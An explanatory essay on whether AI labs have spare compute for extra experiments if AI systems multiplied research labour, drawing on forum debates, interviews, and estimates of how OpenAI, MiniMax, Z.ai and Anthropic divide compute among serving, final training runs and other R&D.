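# Compute overhang in AI labs: whether spare compute exists for running extra experiments

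## What spare compute in a lab would be

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop AI models, learn what improves a model largely by experiment. To test a new training method, a researcher trains one model with it and one without it, then compares the two. Both runs need accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. If a lab gained ten times as many capable researchers overnight, it could run ten times as many experiments only if it had enough accelerators for them. The work that accelerators can do is called "compute". A lab has a compute overhang, in the sense used here, if it has or could quickly get compute that could run worthwhile extra experiments but is not doing so. This matters because AI systems that could do researchers' work would give a lab that kind of sudden gain in staff.

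The compute an experiment takes varies widely. It is often measured in GPU-hours, so a run on 8 GPUs for 10 hours uses 80. Other measures are the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the amount of money spent. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, gives figures for a small language model called SmolLM3. The team's standard test trained a model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. The final training run of the released model used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours, about 950 times as much as one small test. The team had 192 GPUs for experiments, enough to run 24 small tests at a time. Ten times as many researchers working in the same way would want enough GPUs for 240 tests at a time, which is 1,920, or five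 times the number used to train the final model.

In Hugging Face's experience, a change that does harm at small scale will also do harm at large scale, but a change that helps at small scale needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. So a lab needs large experiments as well, and these take most of the compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, and found that 13% of the runs took nearly 89% of the compute, which leaves about 11% for the other 87%. On those proportions, ten times as many of the lighter runs would roughly have doubled the project's compute, a fairly modest demand, whereas ten times as many runs of every size would have multiplied it by ten, which could be impossible.

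The final training of Moshi's components took less than 4% of the project's compute, against well over half for SmolLM3. Novelty explains much of the difference. According to López-Rauhut and colleagues, Moshi's fairly standard language model took 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training did, while the much more original speech model took about 40 times as much. Both projects are much smaller than those of the largest labs, where the proportions may differ.

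Experiments and final training runs also compete for compute with serving, which means running finished models for customers. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from the research institute Epoch AI, a lab short of compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve users. Internal inference means running finished models for a lab's own staff, for tests and to generate training data. R&D compute covers everything except serving. If the new researchers in the opening case are AI systems, running them adds to internal inference and uses the same stock of accelerators that their experiments need.

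*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more extreme version of the question. The interviewer asked them to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, with separate compute for running the copies. That is 900 times the labor, while the compute for experiments and training grows only at its usual rate. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that a backlog of runs was already waiting for compute. Yet they guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. They expected the larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code tends to cost more than running it. Five people from the interviewers' professional networks are a small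 sample, and the numbers are guesses, but they suggest that extra researchers could get more out of the same accelerators, though far less than in proportion to their number.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. It describes a company with the same total compute as a future leading lab but a fifth of the staff, none of them better than today's median, and only a week to work instead of a year. Such a company would presumably waste much of its compute. If so, Greenblatt and Lifland argue, today's labs may also be wasting compute compared with a lab that has 50 times the staff and 50 times as long to think. Their best guess is that this lab would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast. One objection is that extra labor may achieve little without extra compute, which would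 be the case if the elasticity of substitution (the ease with which one input can replace another) were low. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that it is low enough to defeat their argument, because the field has already moved through a more than ten-million-fold increase in compute since 2012. Their case still rests on intuition, and they concede that experiments varying the amount of labor would be a better guide.

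### Three other meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI use "overhang" to mean several things, and the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* advises people to define the term whenever they use it. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines it as the extent to which leading labs could quickly improve their systems, mainly through larger training runs, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. For example, if a government capped training compute and later lifted the cap, labs might jump straight to the scale they would otherwise have reached gradually.

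"Overhang" can also refer to the capacity to run many copies of an AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* describes how the hardware that trained a model can run a large number of AIs once training is done. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives an older, broader definition that includes any hardware people could divert to powerful AI systems as soon as the software existed. This kind of overhang could supply the researchers in the opening case, but not the compute for their experiments, because a chip running a copy is not free for anything else.

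Steve Newman, on his site Second Thoughts, applies the word "overhang" to the whole economy in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before late 2022, the chip industry was making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch that capacity to AI. He thinks demand has since overtaken supply. Spare capacity in the world's chip factories can grow or shrink without a matching change in the number of free accelerators at a particular lab.

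### Four forms of spare compute

In the plainest sense, a lab's spare compute is its idle accelerators, those that are switched on and available but have no job on them. Occupancy is the share of available accelerator time that the lab has assigned to jobs, so a cluster of 1,000 accelerators at 90% occupancy has 100 idle on average. Idle accelerators are useful only if enough of them are free when an experiment needs them. If 50 are idle and every waiting experiment needs 64 at once, the lab cannot start any of them.

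Accelerators can also be busy but inefficient. A chip may spend much of a job waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers track this with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the useful arithmetic a job does as a share of the chip's theoretical peak. If better code doubled an experiment's MFU, the same result would take half the chip-hours. MFU does not capture waste from mistakes, because a flawed run can have a high MFU and still produce a result nobody can use. Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the compute in the Moshi logs. Some of that is a normal part of finding out what does not work, and how much a lab could save is very uncertain. Forethought's interviewees gave estimates from 5% to fivefold for how much experiments would speed up if they never had bugs. New researchers could recover part of this waste through their own work, without new hardware.

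Other accelerators may be in use, but on work less valuable than the extra experiments. Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, noticed in 2025 that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem, concluded that he would not get enough compute for it inside Google, and left, as he told the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Google was meanwhile using its TPUs for cloud customers, search and Gemini itself. Whether any of that work was worth less than Dai's project is a matter of judgement, and Google maintains that its compute goes to the most important priorities. The comparison also has to include what the lab would give up, because taking accelerators from paying customers would reduce the revenue that buys more accelerators.

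People who have worked inside labs disagree about how much compute goes to work of questionable value. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that labs already optimized their GPU use closely. Another thought better organization could bring large gains, because parts of a company may pursue such work, but added that the exceptional experiments, which bring most of the progress, probably get run anyway. When the interviewer asked how much a project would speed up with better prioritization of people and hardware, the numerical answers ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

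Hardware that the lab could soon rent or buy also counts as spare, but only if the experiments are worth the price and the machines arrive in time to be useful. In late 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more per hour than a year earlier, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and established suppliers were requiring multi-year contracts with larger down payments. New capacity is also slow to arrive, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that longer waits may make compute for experiments harder to obtain.

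Yet some firms apparently have too much compute even in a tight market. In December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI startups had rented more than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one well-known startup, with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, had begun to resell its excess to other firms. What brokers have heard about startups is weak evidence about the largest labs, but a lab with money could in principle rent the startups' excess compute.

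### Why a full cluster may still have something to spare

People who doubt that more researchers would speed up AI research often point out that labs' accelerators already run day and night. But we can't tell from this how useful the least valuable running job is, which may matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that a lab has 1,000 accelerators, all busy all week, and that its managers could score the usefulness of each job in points.

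| Job | Accelerators | Value of the week's work | Value per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Promising experiments | 300 | 2,400 | 8 |
| Routine repeats of old tests | 150 | 300 | 2 |
| A series of runs whose results nobody will read | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7,705 | 7.7 on average |

New researchers now arrive with more experiments than the cluster can hold, each worth 3 points per accelerator. Although that is well below the average of 7.7, the lab would gain by running some of them, because 200 accelerators are on work worth 2 points or less. Giving those accelerators to the newcomers would lose 305 points and gain 600, raising the value of the week's work by about 4%. A manager who looked only at the average would turn the newcomers away and miss this gain. If the new experiments were worth only 1 point per accelerator, the lab would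 benefit only from replacing the unread runs, which use 50 accelerators, and the gain would be less than 1%. If they were worth 9 points, it would benefit from replacing everything except the final training run, and the gain would be 23%. Occupancy stays at 100% in all three cases.

Whether a lab has spare compute depends on the marginal value of compute, which is the value one more accelerator would add or, equivalently, the value the lab would lose by giving up the accelerator it uses least well. Let *v* be the value per accelerator of the least valuable running job, and *w* the value per accelerator of the best waiting experiment. If jobs are easy to switch, the lab has spare compute whenever *w* is greater than *v*. For an idle accelerator, *v* is zero, and for a rented one, the rental price replaces *v*. The amount of spare compute therefore depends on the researchers as well as the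 hardware, because better ideas raise *w*.

No real manager has such a column of scores. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than all the rest. If so, most experiments will look like poor uses of compute once the results are in, even if the lab chose each one sensibly. Anyone claiming that the lab had spare accelerators would have to show that it could have identified the weak jobs beforehand and had something better to run.

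## Three views on whether labs have compute to spare

Few people outside a lab can tell how useful its least valuable computing job is, so much of the public debate relies on argument rather than measurement. Some people think labs have no compute to spare and that extra researchers would mostly wait for it. Others think a lab could find the compute by taking it from other work, using it better or renting more. A third group thinks better research would need little extra compute, because good researchers could learn far more from the accelerators a lab already has. The second and third views are compatible.

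### The case that labs have nothing to spare

In an online forum discussion in December 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the thought experiment about slow corporations, argued that AI systems could soon do much of the engineering in labs and make researchers far more productive. Thane Ruthenis replied that engineers' time was not the bottleneck in research. Ruthenis argued that a lab makes progress by picking the right change to its methods and applying it to a big enough model, which takes compute and good judgement. A wrong pick can waste a training run that costs millions of dollars.

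Extra engineers could run more small tests, but Ruthenis doubted that they would learn much from them. Some changes help a small model but not a large one, or the other way round. A lab must also get each change to work alongside the others in its system. For example, one improvement might need the model's internal data in a particular form, while another makes training much faster by always keeping the data in a different form. Someone must then drop one or find a clever way to combine them, and Ruthenis thought that only senior researchers know the whole system well enough to do this. Hugging Face's experience only partly supports this pessimism, because its small tests could at least rule out bad ideas with little compute.

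Even if small tests were worth more, Ruthenis expected labs to lack the compute to run ten times as many, because their accelerators would already be running experiments day and night. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had struggled to get compute, and Ruthenis took this as indirect evidence that the company had none to spare.

Hiring seemed to support the same view. Labs have vast amounts of money, so if a shortage of engineers were leaving good experiments undone, they would presumably have hired more until the shortage ended. They can also draw on academic and open-source researchers, who already test a wide variety of ideas. Ruthenis concluded that labs already had about as many mid-level engineers as they could use.

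Running automated researchers would also take compute away from their own experiments. Overall, Ruthenis guessed that AI systems short of human-level generality might at most double the speed of AI research.

Another participant calculated how a tenfold gain in labor can shrink to something like that. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for runs delayed by a shortage of compute. If they code ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 55 days, 50 of them waiting, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. But if only 10 of the original 100 days were spent waiting, the project would take 19 days, making it more than five times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the waiting is unavoidable, and Greenblatt pointed out that people who worked ten times as fast would rearrange their work to wait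 less.

### Replies to that case

Ruthenis had relied on a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". One reply was that the remark dated from 2017 and that Sutskever might no longer believe it. He made it in a June 2017 email to Elon Musk and others, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months. Engineers had recently learned to join hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment, so a large cluster could run an experiment 100 times as big in about the same time. Before that, a large cluster could only run more experiments at once, which he considered much less useful.

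So the remark compares the size of experiments with their number, not compute with people. A month later, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", although the same email asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The emails support Ruthenis on the value of large experiments, but give little support to the claim that more researchers would hardly help, at least for an organization as small as OpenAI was then.

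Greenblatt estimated the cost of running automated researchers. He imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, each active a quarter of the time because it would often be waiting for experiments. At the public price of $15 per million tokens (the word fragments a model produces), their output would cost roughly $400,000 a year, about as much as a salary. If a researcher's experiments used 2,000 GPUs all year at $2 an hour each, they would cost $35 million, and the copies would add only about 1% to that. Greenblatt expected the first AI systems capable of the work to be expensive, but he still thought labs would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI researchers.

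He answered the hiring argument by saying that AI engineers would differ from the ones a lab can hire today. A lab that sees no point in hiring more people at human salaries might still be eager for competent engineers that cost almost nothing, work ten times as fast and never stop. Speed matters especially when each step of a project depends on the one before, because adding more people who work at the ordinary pace may not shorten the project. He also noted that AI companies seem about as keen to hire fast, capable engineers as they are to hire research scientists, which would be odd if execution hardly mattered.

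According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the superstars at frontier labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars. We would expect this if compute were scarce. A researcher who directs $35 million of compute a year, and gets 10% more out of it than a colleague would, is worth an extra $3.5 million, so a lab may well prefer one exceptional person to several adequate ones. But high pay would also make sense if good ideas were scarce and labs were using their accelerators for mediocre experiments, so we can't tell from salaries alone which is true.

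Ruthenis's guess rested partly on a low opinion of AI systems. Ruthenis thought models up to late 2024 had made almost no progress in research judgement or reliability, but conceded that later models could prove this wrong. If AI systems turn out to have good judgement, the claim that senior researchers' attention limits progress becomes much weaker, but the claim about full clusters is unaffected.

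### The case that a lab could find the compute

A lab's current division of compute suits the researchers it has now. If it had ten times as many capable researchers, its managers would have a reason to move accelerators from other work to experiments. On this view, today's experiment budget is not a fixed limit on what future researchers could do.

Another participant in the December 2024 discussion put numbers on the argument, guessing that labs used about 63% of their compute for training, 33% for inference and 4% for experiments. If a lab stopped training and gave that compute to experiments, their share would rise from 4% to 67%, more than sixteenfold, without new hardware or any effect on service to customers. That would be enough for ten times as many researchers, each using as much compute as before, with some left over to run the researchers themselves if they were AI systems.

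The figure depends almost entirely on the 4%, which was an admitted guess. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) drew that conclusion from new evidence in the stock-market listings of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs use less than half of R&D compute, giving their share to other R&D would less than double the compute that work gets. A lab that stopped these full-scale runs would also have no new model to release, and it would lose what Ruthenis considered the most informative experiments.

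Labs might also find spare compute in the hardware that serves their users. Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that much of the money other AI companies raise is earmarked for inference, and that they spread their research compute over many projects and kinds of data. He was arguing that SSI's compute disadvantage was smaller than it looked, but his account also suggests that a rival could free up compute by concentrating on one line of research. Even without changing its priorities, a lab might run experiments on its serving hardware at night, when fewer people use its chatbots.

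One objection is that companies cannot shift compute so easily between uses. According to a comment elsewhere online, leading labs give each research team a budget in advance, and the teams always queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. If that is right, a drop in customer demand on a given day may do little for research. Managers can change the budgets, however. The participant who made the 63/33/4 guess accepted that a surge in research would need a high-level change of direction, away from scaling up current methods and releasing slightly better products as soon as possible. Managers are more likely to make that change if they expect a lot from the new researchers. The same participant feared that a pause on large training runs could force the change by pushing many skilled researchers towards a wider range of new ideas.

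A lab might also get more work out of each accelerator. One participant expected AI systems to become extremely good at optimizing the software that trains and runs models, and pointed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an example of what skilled people can already do. Better software could offset the compute used to run AI researchers. At Greenblatt's ratio of five to one, running them would take a sixth of the combined compute budget, leaving five-sixths for experiments. The lab would break even if their improvements gave 20% more results from each chip-hour.

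Finally, a lab could rent more hardware. The final training run of a leading model may need an enormous single cluster, which takes a long time to build, but smaller experiments can run in many ordinary data centers. A participant who made this point said that labs were limited by money rather than by the 100,000 or so H100s in a single giant data center, since the world already had millions. At Greenblatt's price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost $175 million, enough for about 300,000 tests of the size that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. Frontier labs' tests are probably much larger, and rental prices have risen since. But AI systems that could automate research would presumably attract a great deal of investment.

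This part of the case is strongest for one lab acting alone. If every leading lab gained automated researchers at about the same time, they would bid against each other for the same accelerators and drive up the price. Renting also does not help with experiments close to the size of a final run, because several small clusters are a poor substitute for one large one.

### The case that better research needs little extra compute

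In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever expressed a very different view from his 2017 email. He said compute had grown so much that it was "far from obvious" that research needed the largest amount of it. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. He still thought building the very best system takes much more compute, especially when every lab uses the same basic approach.

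Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A lab with 50 promising ideas would need a way to find out which of them was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas to itself and to others. He has an interest in saying so, because SSI had much less money than its competitors. It had raised $3 billion in total, while companies like OpenAI were spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, according to estimates Patel cited. Sutskever's examples are also famous successes, so they show that a great idea can start small, but not how much compute the field used on ideas that failed.

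A participant in the 2024 discussion said that testing how a minor change affects a lab's largest model takes a lot of compute and little of a researcher's time, while exploring unfamiliar methods at small scale takes little compute and a lot of a researcher's time. This participant thought that leading labs concentrated too much on minor changes, and that AI researchers could search neglected parts of neuroscience and computer science for better ideas. Another pointed to DeepSeek's V3 model, whose training run cost only $5.6 million, though that figure excludes the research behind it. Ruthenis agreed that big advances probably lay in less familiar areas but thought they would need more expert attention. When a new kind of model fails, for instance, someone has to work out whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug.

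Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most systematic case that abundant researchers could get around a shortage of compute. It suggests they could think of better ideas, design more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale, improve every part of the software and stop runs as soon as the result is clear. For example, if eight of ten equal-sized experiments are plainly failing a quarter of the way through, stopping them then would reduce the total compute used to 40% of what was planned, so the lab could run two and a half times as many experiments. Real results are seldom so clear so early, and labs surely stop some failing runs already, but researchers with time to watch every run would presumably catch more.

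Judgement about what to try may matter even more. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The group is small and nobody has tested this, but their answers suggest that people in the field see large differences in how well researchers use the same resources.

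Algorithmic progress also has a feedback effect. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same accelerators. Forethought concludes that the real limit is the number of experiments, which can keep growing as algorithms improve, even if hardware stays the same.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the frontier matter, such as those that each use 1% of the lab's compute. A lab can never run more than 100 of those at once, however efficient its algorithms are. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. It adds that over the past ten years the size of training runs has grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has apparently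 not slowed. This is fairly good evidence that the number of such experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about a lab whose compute stays fixed, because researchers' total compute kept growing over those years.

The sceptic also replies that ideas get harder to find. Once researchers have removed the waste from their experiments, each further advance may need more experiments than the last, and progress will slow unless the lab gets more hardware. Forethought accepts that this could happen. Its author's best guess is that compute would not be a serious obstacle early on, but could become one after algorithms had improved by a few factors of ten.

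Labs that are already short of compute offer a partial test of whether clever researchers can easily do without it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Scarcity pushes such labs to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known methods for saving compute. But Epoch AI thinks efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, and it notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. This counts against the idea that talent can easily replace compute, though the comparison is imperfect because the richer labs also pay more and probably attract the best researchers.

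### Where the views part

These disagreements are partly about the size of several gains that multiply together. In an invented example, a lab whose accelerators are all busy doubles the share of compute that goes to experiments, gets 30% more useful work from each chip, and learns to get the same information from experiments half the size. It can then run 2 × 1.3 × 2 = 5.2 times as many experiments, though none of the changes looks dramatic. If each gain were only 10%, it could run about 1.3 times as many, and Ruthenis would be roughly right. People who agree that clusters are full can therefore still disagree about how much extra research would fit on them.

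The first factor depends on how labs divide their compute. A lab that uses 4% of its compute for experiments could move a lot more to them, while a lab that already uses most of it for experiments could move very little. It also matters whether managers would accept a later model release or fewer paying customers in return for more research.

How well labs use their hardware is a separate question, because a lab could give experiments a generous share of its compute and then waste much of it. Low efficiency alone doesn't show that a lab has spare compute. It also has to be true that more researchers could remove the waste in less time than it takes to buy new accelerators.

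The views differ most on how useful more compute would be. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, a thousand extra small ones may be worth little, and a lab could have many spare hours of compute without benefiting much. If small experiments are informative too, even a modest amount of spare compute could teach a lab a lot. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

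Ruthenis read the Superalignment team's difficulty getting compute as a sign that OpenAI had none to spare. But a refusal shows only that a manager rated the request below what the accelerators were already doing. Excellent experiments may have been using all the accelerators, or the manager may have put a low value on safety research and left them running something mediocre. To tell which, we would need to know whether other teams with good proposals were turned down too.

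## How labs divide compute among customers, training and experiments

Outsiders can now roughly estimate how four labs divide their compute, three of them from the documents that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. These estimates suggest that labs could shift much less compute to experiments than one forum participant's guess from December 2024 implied. The participant guessed that experiments took only 4% of a lab's compute, in which case stopping all training would free enough compute to run more than sixteen times as many experiments. Outsiders could not check the guess at the time because labs rarely publish how they divide their compute.

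### Final training runs and the rest of R&D

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and other R&D.

To find out whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, 22.6% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was 23 times as large as Z.ai's, but all three companies spent most of their R&D compute budgets on something other than final runs.

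The prospectuses give only the total, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs themselves. A lab pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. They therefore compared each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. For each of these models they took an estimate of the operations used in training and converted it to dollars:

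cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one GPU does in an hour. For example, suppose a hypothetical model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Nvidia H800, the chip Denain and Wu assumed, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At an MFU of 25%, one GPU does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, so training takes 3.4 million GPU-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

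Outsiders don't know the true MFU or price. Denain and Wu considered it plausible that MFU was 15% to 35% for ordinary training and that the price was $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the invented model could have cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. To account for this uncertainty, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew 50,000 combinations of plausible values and calculated the result for each. Each draw applied the same MFU and price to all the models, because Denain and Wu assumed that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out between models, which keeps the ranges wide.

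A single model can also change the result a lot. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, probably cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's total for final runs. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, though this is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. The estimates are also weak for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Denain and Wu give its MFU as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Halving the MFU doubles the estimated cost of this stage, so the choice of range could matter for models that relied on it heavily. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside providers, not hardware the company owns, so its share for final runs may be too high.

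These figures measure spending, not the operations the chips performed. Final runs tend to keep the hardware busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10% of the money but performed twice as many operations per dollar as experiments, they would account for 18% of the operations. Spending may still be the better measure of how much compute a lab could reallocate. Cancelling a final run would free a certain number of chip-hours, and the experiments that replaced it would presumably be as inefficient as other experiments.

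Denain and Wu had expected labs behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, to train on, so another company's accelerators generated some of its training data. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle whether the expectation holds.

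### Anthropic's customers and its own work

The split between customers and R&D is clearest for Anthropic, which filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use.

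| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times |
| Free access (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 times |

A year earlier, Anthropic's own work had used only about half of the compute. Its customers then increased their spending fourteenfold, but compute for serving them grew much more slowly than compute for R&D.

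Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It has also built software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This suggests managers could move a good deal of compute between customers and researchers. But the company does not disclose how it decides the split, and a shared pool can still be divided into fixed budgets.

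R&D got its two-thirds even though customers would have used more compute. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It has a reason to tell investors this, because it is selling shares, but customers had noticed the shortage months earlier. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying users running into usage limits and outages because Anthropic's servers could not keep up.

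Anthropic's managers gave most of the company's compute to R&D, even though each dollar of compute spent on paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue and more customers were waiting. They presumably expected a large return from R&D. Another dollar spent on serving customers would probably have earned less than that average, because some of the users who hit limits pay a flat monthly fee. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, puts subscriptions at 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the other 79% came from usage-based charges.

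This is moderately good evidence that Anthropic doesn't treat its research compute as cheap. It is less informative about the marginal value of that compute, since some teams may still use the last part of their budgets on weak experiments.

To get more machines quickly, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at prices "significantly" above those in its multi-year contracts, according to an amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its total bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.86 billion, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra. Part of the increase came from the higher prices, so the amount of compute grew by less than the bill.

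Hardware seems to have limited Anthropic more than money did in 2026. At the end of September, the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 13 times the quarter's compute bill. One argument for plentiful spare compute in the December 2024 discussion was that money limited labs more than hardware did. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, notes that labs must often book capacity years before they know how much their customers will use. A lab that underestimates demand can therefore run short of machines even when it has plenty of money.

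### How much compute a lab could move

We can use these figures to calculate how much compute a lab would gain for R&D by drastically changing its priorities. If OpenAI had cancelled its final training runs in 2024 and given their compute to its other R&D, the other R&D would have had $5.0 billion of compute instead of $4.5 billion, or 1.11 times as much. If Anthropic had stopped serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, its R&D compute would have risen from $5.93 billion to $8.31 billion, or 1.4 times as much.

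| What the lab moves | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: final runs to other R&D | $4.5 billion | $5.0 billion | 1.11 times |
| Z.ai, 2024–25: final runs to other R&D | $189 million | $216 million | 1.14 times |
| MiniMax, 2024–25: final runs to other R&D | $109 million | $141 million | 1.29 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025: paid serving to R&D | $1.20 billion | $2.22 billion | 1.85 times |
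| Anthropic, first half of 2026: paid serving to R&D | $5.93 billion | $8.31 billion | 1.40 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026: paid and free serving to R&D | $5.93 billion | $8.95 billion | 1.51 times |

All of these are far below the sixteenfold increase implied by the 4% guess, which assumed that training used about sixteen times as much compute as experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D other than final training runs used nine times as much compute as the final runs. The guess assumed that most of a lab's compute could be moved to research, but by that estimate research in the broad sense already had most of it.

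Even together, the two changes would fall far short of a sixteenfold increase. If Anthropic divides its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with a tenth going to final runs, its other R&D used about $5.3 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Putting all $8.95 billion of its compute into that other R&D, with none for customers or final runs, would have provided just under 1.7 times as much. With ten times as many researchers, each would have had about a sixth of the compute that each researcher actually had.

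If Anthropic had moved all of its paid serving compute to R&D, it would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue to gain $2.4 billion of compute. Moving a quarter of it would have raised R&D compute by 10% and, if revenue fell in proportion, lost the company about $4 billion. Anthropic's cash could have covered that loss for a while, but customers who had to go elsewhere might not have come back, and the company's contracts commit it to large payments for many years.

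OpenAI would have lost less immediate revenue by cancelling its final runs, and the small gain from doing so, 1.11 times, is an average over a year. If a final run took half of a lab's R&D accelerators for ten weeks, it would use about 10% of the year's R&D compute. Cancelling it would double the compute for other research during those ten weeks and leave it unchanged for the other 42. A lab that suddenly acquired many capable researchers during a big run could therefore briefly gain much more from stopping it than the annual figures suggest.

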